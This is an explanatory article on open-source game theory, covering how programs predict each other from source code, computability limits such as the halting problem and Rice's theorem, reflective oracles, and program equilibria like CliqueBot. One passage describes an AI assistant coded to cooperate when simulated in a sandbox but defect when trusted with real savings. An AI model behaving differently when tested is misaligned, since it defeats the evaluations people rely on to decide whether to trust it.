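# Source Code as Evidence of an Agent's Future Behaviour

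## What does it mean to predict an agent from its code?

Anyone who has a program's source code can study it before the program runs. Decision theory and game theory treat this as a prediction problem, in which a reader inspects an agent's source code to work out what the agent will do when the two meet. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this area open-source game theory and count institutions as agents too, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as one program can read another's source code. How well the reader can predict the agent from its code depends largely on circumstances outside the code.

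The following Python program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D):

```
def agent(opponent_source):
    if len(opponent_source) < 200:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

The program receives its opponent's source code as text, cooperates if the text is shorter than 200 characters, and defects otherwise. From these five lines a reader can conclude that the program always stops, returns only C or D, and treats the same opponent the same way every time. Two copies would cooperate with each other, because the program is only about 110 characters long. It would also cooperate with a program that always defects, since that program is even shorter. But the reader can't tell from the code alone whether the agent will cooperate, because that depends on the opponent's text. These conclusions are also only about the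 five lines, while the reader wanted to predict an agent that will act later and may be running different code by then.

### Programs, inputs and self-reference

Source code is the text that specifies a program's behaviour, and an input is any data the program receives when it runs. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that if the code of such a program bets heads in some game, then all agents running that code bet heads, given the same starting conditions. The starting conditions matter because many programs keep a memory. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, counts any stored data that a program uses as part of the program. On his view, an agent that records its past games and uses the record becomes a new type of agent as the record grows. One could equally treat the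 record as an input. Either way, a reader who has only the instructions is missing part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

A randomised program also draws on a source of chance, and its code fixes a probability for each output. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player, Bob, sends in a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3. A reader who understands the robot's code but can't foresee its random numbers learns only those probabilities, which don't help them win, while a reader who can foresee the numbers wins every round. Suppose Bob instead has three robots, each of which can play only one move, and draws lots to decide which to send. Reading the code of the robot he sends then reveals its move. The simplest approach is to treat a random number as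 one more input, which the reader may or may not know.

Programs can also refer to themselves. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) draws on John von Neumann's observation from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or other programs can read. A program that later authors named CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own and cooperates only if the two match exactly. Writing such a program seems difficult because pasting its full text into itself makes it longer, so the pasted copy no longer matches.

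Howard gets round this with an algorithm in plain English, made up of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are, roughly, to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes both checks is a copy of the algorithm, though the algorithm contains a copy of only its own first half. His appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC, made up of 18 lines of working code, 18 DATA lines that repeat them, and an END. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text in this way a quine. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point to two results in logic, the diagonal lemma and Kleene's recursion theorem, that make the trick available in general. Assuming that every program can read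 its own source, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) does, therefore loses no generality.

### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

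If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets -1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defection is one unit better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for the column player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In symbols, with u₁ and u₂ for the two players' payoffs, (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 instead of 0.

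The dominance argument compares the row player's two acts while holding the column player's act fixed. This is harmless if neither player's choice can affect the other's, but doubtful in a program game, where each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and outputs an action in the underlying game (the base game). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that a player's choice in a program game can affect what the opponent does.

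The trust game comes from Kovařík and colleagues. Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which it will use to make a profit of $40,000. If Alice walks away, both get 0. If she trusts the robot, it can cooperate and split the profit, which gives 20 to each (in thousands), or defect and keep her money, which gives -100 to Alice and 100 to Bob. Alice can foresee that Bob earns more if the robot defects, so she walks away in every Nash equilibrium. Her problem is to predict what the robot will do. If p is the probability that it cooperates, her expected payoff from trusting it is 20p - 100(1 - p) = 120p - 100, so she should trust it when p is above 5/6, about 83%.

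*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) traces Newcomb's problem to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. In the version that *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sets out, a predictor examines a person and then presents two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the person to take both. Here, the predictor examines an agent's source code instead. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, yet agents that take only the opaque box tend to get the $1,000,000.

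Such a predictor can seem implausible when it has to predict a human being. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* argues that reliably predicting a person's choice here would require a simulation so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of the person. Anyone who has a program's code can easily copy the program. In Howard's example from the prisoner's dilemma, a program on a fast computer always has time to work out what a program on a slow computer will do, and then plays the same move. With the payoffs above, the slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, and Howard remarks that it is in effect facing Newcomb's problem.

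Several people came up, more or less independently, with the idea of games between programs that read each other. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program in an unpublished article of 1984. Ken Binmore suggested in 1987 that players might exchange their Gödel numbers (integers that encode their programs) before a game begins, though he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational, as LaVictoire and colleagues note. Howard credits Binmore with the idea of recognising an opponent's type, and learned of McAfee's result only when his own 1988 paper was about to go to press. Howard wanted a clear model of Anatol Rapoport's argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and should therefore both cooperate. He built one by assuming that the players know each other's algorithms, instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational.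 Ariel Rubinstein devoted a section of a 1998 book to the subject, and in 2004 Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the idea of these games, while *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) lists McAfee first.

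### Entailment and evidence

Sometimes an agent's act follows from its code with certainty. For the code to entail the act in this sense, and for the reader to know it, four conditions have to hold:

1. Authenticity: the code that the reader sees is the code that will act.
2. Persistence: nobody, the agent included, changes the code between the reading and the act.
3. Known inputs: the reader knows everything that the program will receive when it runs, including stored data and random numbers.
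4. A capable reader: the reader can work out what the code does with those inputs.

When all of these conditions hold, the reader can calculate what the agent will do. The length-checking program, for example, is certain to return C when it receives a text of 150 characters. If authenticity, persistence or knowledge of the inputs fails, the reader's calculation uses the wrong program or the wrong inputs. If only the reader's ability falls short, the code still determines the act, but the reader can't work out what it is. Critch and colleagues show this with a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will defect against it, and cooperates if it finds none. Its opponent in their example is DefectBot, whose entire code is an instruction to defect. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates because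 no proof is that short, even though DefectBot's code already guarantees that it will defect. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

If the reader is unsure of any of the conditions, the code only changes how probable each behaviour is. Suppose Bob has shown Alice code that cooperates, and she is 95% sure of each of the four conditions. Suppose also that the conditions are independent and, pessimistically, that the robot defects if any of them fails. Her probability that the robot cooperates is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and trusting it would lose her roughly $2,300 on average. If she were 96% sure of each condition, the probability would be about 85%, and trusting the robot would be barely worth it.

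Seeing Bob's code may also leave the probability that he is honest unchanged. If Alice starts at 50%, and a dishonest Bob is as likely as an honest one to show her cooperative code, she should stay at 50%. If an honest Bob always shows such code and a dishonest Bob manages to pass it off only one time in ten, the same code should raise her estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

Duclaux and colleagues build this range into a model. Instead of its opponent's source, a program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. Transparency is full when the belief puts all its weight on the true program, and absent when the belief stays the same whatever the opponent submits, which effectively returns the player to the base game. A reader can sometimes be certain what a program will do without knowing exactly which program it is.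 For example, a reader who knows only that the opponent is some variant of DefectBot, with unknown comments and spacing, can still deduce that it will defect.

### When the input contains the reader

Predicting an agent from its code requires knowing its inputs, which is hard once the agent can respond to the reader. Even when only one side reads the other's code, an assumption is needed. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider a case where Alice can pay to run an AI assistant's code in a sandbox before she trusts it with her savings. They explicitly assume that the assistant either doesn't learn whether Alice has simulated it or can't react to that information. Without this assumption, Alice would be testing the program on one input and using it on another, and a programmer could add a line that makes it cooperate in the sandbox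 but defect when it handles her savings.

If the agent moves second, the reader's action is one of the agent's inputs. The reader can handle this by computing the agent's reply to each action the reader could take, then choosing the action with the best result.

Prediction gets harder when the agent's input is the reader's own source code. The length-checking agent will cooperate with a reader whose program has 150 characters. But suppose the reader's program has to confirm during the game that its opponent is the length-checking agent before it picks a move. The code for this check could easily push the program past 200 characters, and the agent would then defect. The forecast of cooperation would be wrong because it was made for the shorter program.

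The length-checking agent ignores what its opponent's code does. Suppose instead that the agent's choice depends on what the reader will do. The reader has its own source code, so in one sense it knows the input completely. But it is waiting for the agent's output before it settles on an action, and that output depends on the action. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the simplest case. If two programs each begin by running the other, neither finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end.

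Howard ran into the same regress and proposed requiring every program to answer within a set time or number of steps. This guarantees that the game ends, but it doesn't give either program a prediction of the other. If both have the same limit, the first can't finish simulating the second while the second is simulating the first, so both reach the limit and play the default moves their programmers chose. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always stop. In an ordinary programming language, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

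## What can no reader work out from code?

The proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop goes back to a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. Suppose somebody has written a function called `halts`, which takes the text of a program and an input. It always finishes and it is always right, returning True if the program would stop on that input and False if the program would run forever. Anyone could then write this program:

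```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
    return "C"
```

The program receives the text of some program and calls `halts` to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the result is True, `contrary` loops forever. If the result is False, it stops and returns C. Now give `contrary` its own text:

1. If `halts` returns True, `contrary` enters the loop and never stops, so True was wrong.
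2. If `halts` returns False, `contrary` skips the loop and stops, so False was wrong.

There is no third possibility, so nobody can write `halts` in any programming language. More computing power doesn't help, because the argument holds however long `halts` takes to run.

### From stopping to cooperating

A reader usually wants to know more than whether a program stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers nearly every other question about what programs do. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. A property is behavioural if two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs always share it. "Cooperates with at least one opponent" is behavioural, but "is shorter than 200 characters" isn't, because two programs can behave identically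 and differ in length. Formally, let φₚ be the function that program p computes, undefined wherever p never stops. If a set S of such functions contains φₚ for some programs p but not for all, then no program decides, for every p, whether φₚ is in S.

The question "will this program ever cooperate?" shows how the proof goes. Suppose a function `ever_cooperates` always answered it correctly. Take any program P and any input x, and write:

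```
def wrapper(opponent_source):
    run(P, x)
    return "C"
```

The wrapper ignores its opponent, runs P on x, and cooperates once P has finished, so it cooperates with everyone if P stops on x and never cooperates if P runs forever. Calling `ever_cooperates` on the wrapper would therefore determine whether P stops on x. Since P and x could be anything, this would solve the halting problem. The same argument rules out a general method for deciding whether a program cooperates with one particular opponent, or with a copy of itself.

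These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but a reader may still be able to prove something about a particular program, as one can for the length-checking program by looking at its five lines. A method can also never give a wrong answer if it is allowed to return "don't know" for some programs. It is easier to establish that a program sometimes cooperates than that it never does. A reader can run the program against every possible opponent, giving each more and more steps, and will eventually see it cooperate if it ever does. If it never does, the reader may wait forever without finding out.

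A short program can be very hard to predict. Consider an agent that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and cooperates as soon as it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. The agent's code is a few lines long and easy to understand, but a reader would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to work out whether the agent will ever cooperate.

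### An agent that does the opposite

A reader that has to predict only one agent may seem safe from these theorems. It isn't safe if the agent's programmer had that reader in mind. Let the reader be a program that takes an agent's source code and returns a prediction, C or D. The agent does the following:

```
def contrarian(reader_source):
    guess = run(reader_source, my_source)
    if guess == "C":
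        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Here `my_source` is the agent's own text, which it can reconstruct with the quine trick. The agent runs the reader on that text and does the opposite of what the reader predicts, defecting if the prediction is C and cooperating if it is D. If the reader never finishes, it makes no prediction.

A second reader can predict the contrarian correctly. It runs the first reader, sees that the prediction is C, and concludes that the contrarian will defect. So the contrarian's code and input together determine its act. The first reader fails only because its own prediction is part of that input.

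To do the opposite of what a reader predicts, a contrarian agent must learn the prediction. It can simulate the reader, if it has the reader's code and enough time to run it, or the reader can disclose the prediction. A reader that keeps both its code and its prediction secret can predict the contrarian like any other program. But the prediction is hard to hide from an agent that moves second. In the trust game, suppose Alice lends Bob's robot the money only if she predicts that it will cooperate. The robot can then infer her prediction from the loan, and a contrarian robot will keep the money.

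Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, which Michael Scriven set out in 1965. In a deterministic universe, everything that happens should be predictable in principle. Yet it seems possible to build a device in such a universe that learns of any prediction about itself and falsifies it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, respond that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict all its future states, but a predictor inside it may be unable to, even if it knows the laws and the starting conditions. Some philosophers have used the paradox to argue that determinism leaves room for free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects that argument and claims that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

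When the agent is a program, we can show exactly why the first reader fails. Let x be the prediction that reaches the agent, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The contrarian plays 1 - x, so the prediction is correct only if x = 1 - x. The only solution is x = 1/2, but the reader has to predict either 0 or 1. It therefore fails because no answer it could give would be correct, not because it is missing a fact about the agent. This fits the distinction that Rummens and Cuypers draw. It also gives some support to the dissenting paper, since an observer whose prediction never reaches the agent can predict everything it does.

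### Rational players as machines

Game theorists encountered the contrarian when they tried to model a perfectly rational player as a computing machine. Binmore made one such attempt in 1987, in *Modeling Rational Players*. In a passage that LaVictoire and colleagues quote, he says that rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. This standard is demanding because a player must respond well to every kind of opponent, including those that reason quite differently from itself.

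Binmore, quoted in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), concluded that a universal Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program) can predict an opposing machine from its design. But it can't predict its opponents perfectly and also take part in the game. Binmore held that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal in this sense.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each correctly predicts the other's choice and plays the best reply. If the matcher plays heads, the mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. But then the matcher would have predicted tails and played tails too. The same contradiction arises if the matcher plays tails, so no pair of choices lets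 both programs predict correctly and play the best reply.

In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) considered games between Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input, and proved that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He extends the result to the case where every machine is an economic optimiser, so it doesn't depend on bizarre opponents such as the contrarian. He interprets this as a consequence of the fact that one can't always decide whether a player is rational.

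How serious this is depends on the game. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, so a program can always give the best reply without predicting anything. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that rational play is also possible, and leads to a Nash equilibrium, when the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms. Canning found many other combinations of games and opponents for which rational play is possible, but each needs its own algorithm. A programmer therefore has to decide in advance which opponents to be rational against, and Binmore's standard doesn't allow for that.

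Repeated games add a further obstacle. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, start from strategies that can be played by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, limited memory. Every such strategy has a best reply that an automaton can play, but finding it may take a more powerful machine. They asked whether this gap disappears if the players are Turing machines, and found that it doesn't, because some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best reply that a Turing machine can play. The best move now depends on what the opponent would do in endlessly many later rounds, and working that out can require knowing whether a program ever halts.

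### Readers and agents with limited time

Real programs have to act by some deadline, and with a deadline the halting problem no longer applies. A reader can find out whether a program stops within n steps by running it for n steps. The difficulty is now computing time, because no method is much faster than this for every program.

To see why, suppose that a function `fast_halts` could always tell whether a program stops within n steps, and needed only n/100 steps to do it. Someone could then write a program that calls `fast_halts` on its own text. If the result is "it stops within n steps", the program loops for more than n steps. If the result is "it doesn't", the program stops at once, after little more than n/100 steps. Either result would be wrong, so `fast_halts` can't exist. Many programs do allow shortcuts, though. For example, a reader doesn't have to count to a billion to see that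 a program will do so and then cooperate.

Whether a reader can predict a contrarian agent, one that tries to do the opposite of whatever the reader predicts, depends on which of them has more time. Suppose that simulating one step of another program takes ten steps, and that the reader uses a million steps to make its prediction. By simulation alone, the reader can follow only the first 100,000 steps of the agent's run. An agent with 11 million steps can simulate the reader's whole run in 10 million, then use the rest to do the opposite of the prediction. An agent with only 50,000 steps can simulate just 5,000 steps of the reader's run before it has to act, while the reader can simulate the agent's whole run in 500,000 steps.

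I. J. Good argued in 1971 that people have free will in the strong sense only if they can think fast enough to outdo whoever is predicting them. An agent that out-computes its predictor also makes prediction difficult in Newcomb's problem. A time limit constrains readers that search for proofs about the code as well as those that simulate it. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, the agent's programmer can also use cryptography to write code with properties that no reader can extract in a realistic amount of computing time.

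### Programs that are easy to read

All these results concern arbitrary or hostile programs, but an agent's programmer often wants others to be able to predict what the agent will do. In the trust game, Bob loses his share of the profit if Alice can't tell what his robot will do, so he has a good reason to write one she can analyse.

Suppose one robot runs a long calculation that may never finish, and then cooperates. Another decides to cooperate, sends the payment, and only then starts the same calculation. Alice has to understand the calculation to predict whether the first robot will cooperate, but not the second. In general, an agent can be as complicated as its tasks require, provided that the part that decides how to treat Alice is simple and the rest can't interfere with it. However, simple code may be unable to handle a complicated situation, and others can more easily find and exploit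 a mistake in it. Bob also needs to know what kind of analysis Alice can do, because she may be able to understand his code with one method but not with another.

LaVictoire and colleagues show that a reader can sometimes work out how agents will act even when their decisions depend on each other. Their agents choose by checking whether certain statements about the opponent have a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or in a slightly stronger system. The stronger systems come from adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the axiom that this new system is consistent, and so on. For any two agents that the paper defines, one of these systems can prove how they will act towards each other. The team also wrote a program that works this out efficiently. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the method applies only to agents in this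 class.

### Predictions that allow for chance

Another possible way out is to let the prediction be a probability, since the equation x = 1 - x then has a solution. Fallenstein and colleagues develop this idea with oracles. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in one step, even if no program could compute the answers. An oracle for the halting problem wouldn't be enough, because a program that consults it can predict ordinary programs but can't, in general, predict other programs that consult it.

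Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

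The third rule handles the contrarian. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and returns the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so M returns 1 with probability 1 - q. If q were below 1/2, M would return 1 more than half the time, and the first rule would require q to be 1. If q were above 1/2, the second rule would require q to be 0. Both are contradictions, so q must be exactly 1/2. The oracle and M then each give 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither answer breaks a rule.

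The two players in matching pennies can use the oracle to choose their moves. Say that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and let a and b be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads. The matcher expects b from heads and 1 - b from tails, so heads is better for it if b is above 1/2. The mismatcher expects 1 - a from heads and a from tails, so heads is better for it if a is below 1/2. Each player builds a small program that returns 1 with the probability

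(expected payoff from heads - expected payoff from tails + 1) / 2

which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether this program returns 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is 1.

The formula comes to b for the matcher and 1 - a for the mismatcher. If b is above 1/2, the oracle has to answer 1 to the matcher, which then plays heads for certain, so a = 1. The mismatcher's program then returns 1 with probability 0, so the oracle has to answer 0, and the mismatcher plays tails for certain. That makes b = 0, a contradiction. If b is below 1/2, the same steps give a = 0 and then b = 1, another contradiction. So b must be 1/2, and a similar argument shows that a must be too. Both players randomise evenly, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each is right about the other's probabilities.

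Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also show that players who use one to predict each other always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. But a player who consults the oracle learns only how likely each of the opponent's acts is, which doesn't help it win at matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, these players both defect even though they can predict each other, because each chooses by the causal effects of its own acts and takes the other's behaviour as given.

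No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce a series of guesses that approaches the oracle's behaviour, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is. An earlier version of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proved this in 2016 for programs with two possible outputs. The 2025 paper extends the result to larger sets of actions and uses it for players who don't know each other's programs and have to learn from experience.

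Such players face the grain of truth problem. A player can learn to predict its opponent only if its initial beliefs don't rule out the strategy the opponent uses. But the opponent's best strategy depends on its own beliefs about the player, so the set of strategies they consider must also contain best replies to beliefs about that set. Small sets of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a given round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. One of these strategies is a best reply to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. Large sets are much harder to find, and according to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years from the first statement of the problem to discover one.

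A set of strategies can contain every computable strategy as well as the best strategies for any reasonable beliefs about other players whose strategies also come from the set. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to choose heads and tails about equally often. Players who don't know the game can still approach an equilibrium by Thompson sampling. Each player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, plays the best strategy for it for a while, and then picks again.

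These players randomise only when two acts have exactly the same value to them. An impossibility result from 2001 changes the payoffs by tiny random amounts, so that exact ties almost never occur. Rational players then stop randomising, and the contradiction in matching pennies returns. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set doesn't allow for changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two acts exactly equal in value. This reply is sound within the model, but it means that the players' ability to predict each other depends on ties that the oracle creates.

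Two other papers from 2025 apply these ideas to agents that are part of the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a universal predictor exists that can describe worlds containing agents that use it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a version of AIXI that uses such an oracle can be approximated by an algorithm that has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted. The paper describes the model's remaining assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. A reader with a deadline gains little from knowing that the algorithm's guesses will eventually settle, because it can't wait for that to happen.

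All the players also have to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a shared culture or parts of a single mind. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve to their own left or right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. Under one reflective oracle both go left, under another both go right, and both oracles are consistent. If the drivers use different oracles, each reasons correctly from their own oracle about what the other would do, but they collide.

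## Can reading each other's code make cooperation stable?

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It compares its opponent's source code with its own, which any computer can do quickly. It doesn't have to predict what its opponent will do, so the limits on predicting programs don't affect it. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

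### The program game

To state this exactly, let u₁ and u₂ be the players' payoffs in the base game. In the program game, player 1 submits a program p and player 2 submits a program q, without seeing each other's choice first. If p(q) is the action that p returns after reading q's source code, player 1's payoff is

U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(q), q(p))

and U₂ is defined in the same way from u₂. If the programs randomise, these are expected payoffs. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so that U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′, and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′.

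The definition also needs a rule for programs that never return an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) either excludes these programs or assigns them a default action, such as defection. Tennenholtz, whose programs always stop, gives a large negative payoff to any player who submits an invalid program.

### Two copies of CliqueBot

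CliqueBot takes only a few lines, where `my_source` is again the program's own text:

```
def cliquebot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot. If player 1 does the same, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other program, CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 0 by defecting, -1 by cooperating, or -x on average by cooperating with probability x. Switching therefore earns player 1 at most 0 instead of 2. The same is true for player 2, so both players submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium.

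Defection still dominates cooperation in the base game. But a player who considers switching programs has to hold the other player's program fixed, not the other player's action, because that program may act differently when it reads different code. The table gives the payoffs for three simple programs, including CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

| | CliqueBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
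| CliqueBot | 2, 2 | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |
| CooperateBot | -1, 3 | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Among these three, CliqueBot never does worse than DefectBot and does better against another CliqueBot. But no program is best against every possible opponent. For example, the only way to earn 2 against a version of CliqueBot with an added comment is to submit an exact copy of that version.

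Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can gain by switching, because DefectBot defects whatever it reads. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because player 1 loses nothing by switching to CliqueBot, and player 2 then gains by doing the same.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same idea works in any game with a finite number of players and actions. To say which payoffs the players can reach, we need two definitions. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can get it, on average, by each choosing actions with some fixed probabilities, independently of the other. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as they can. For player 1, it is

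v₁ = min over player 2's strategies of (max over player 1's strategies of u₁)

where the strategies may be random. In the prisoner's dilemma both threat points are 0, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 0 by defecting.

Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least their threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the row player cooperates with probability a and the column player with probability b, their payoffs are 3b - a and 3a - b. Any a and b that make both payoffs at least 0, the threat point, can occur in a program equilibrium. With a = b = 1, each player gets 2. With a = 1 and b = 1/2, which is also stable, the row player gets only 0.5 and the column player gets 2.5.

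The proof constructs a program that contains both the agreed play and a punishment. For two players, it amounts to this:

```
def agreed(opponent_source, my_role):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return play(deal[my_role])
    return play(punishment[my_role])
```

Both players submit the same text. The variable `my_role` records whether a copy is playing row or column, so the two copies can act differently. In the unequal deal, the row player's copy always cooperates and the column player's copy cooperates half the time. If the row player submits something else, the column player's copy defects and the row player gets at most 0 instead of 0.5, so the row player has a reason to accept the deal even though it favours the column player.

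With more players, the program lists a punishment for each player who might deviate. It compares the submitted texts one by one and punishes the first player whose text differs. This deters a single player from deviating, but a group that deviates together may still gain.

No program equilibrium can give a player less than their threat point. In a two-player game, each player can submit a program that ignores its opponent's code and plays the safest random mixture of actions, which guarantees at least that much. DefectBot does this in the prisoner's dilemma.

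The theorem's name comes from similar results about repeated games. Van der Hoek and colleagues explain that players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation with trigger strategies, which punish anyone who stops cooperating. The punishment has to wait for a later round, so it can't work if the game is played only once. In a program game, a deviation is already visible in the submitted code, so the other program can punish it in the same round.

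### Who may randomise, and when

Tennenholtz's players choose their programs without randomising, but the programs themselves may randomise. They do so independently, which rules out some good deals. Consider a game from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*:

| | Column fights | Column gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Row fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Row gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

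Fighting is dominant, so both fight and get 2 each. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give each of them 5 on average. If instead each fights independently with probability f, each gets 2f² + 10f(1 - f) = 10f - 8f² on average. This is highest at f = 5/8, where it is only 3⅛, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way.

Kalai and colleagues show how to get the full 5. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, which reads the other player's device and returns an action. The devices can't randomise, so to replace the coin toss, each player picks a random number between 0 and 1 and builds it into their device. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.5, the row player fights and the column player gives way. Otherwise, they do the reverse. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves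 0.3, so the row player fights. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is, so neither player can rig the toss.

By their folk theorem, players in any two-player game with finitely many actions can reach any payoffs available through such joint lotteries, provided that each gets at least their threat point. If the devices specify different deals, each returns a fallback action that its owner chose in advance, possibly at random. The other device can't react to this choice, because otherwise a deviator's device could look up the coming punishment and play the best reply to it. Each player can also opt out by choosing an action of the base game that the other player's device can't see.

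In this model, a device also responds to the other device itself, not to the action it returns. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut the other's selling price by $50. No pair of selling prices can satisfy both promises. But if each shop promises to undercut the other's advertised price by $50, both sell at $450. Similarly, each program in a program game responds to the other's source code, which is fixed before either program runs.

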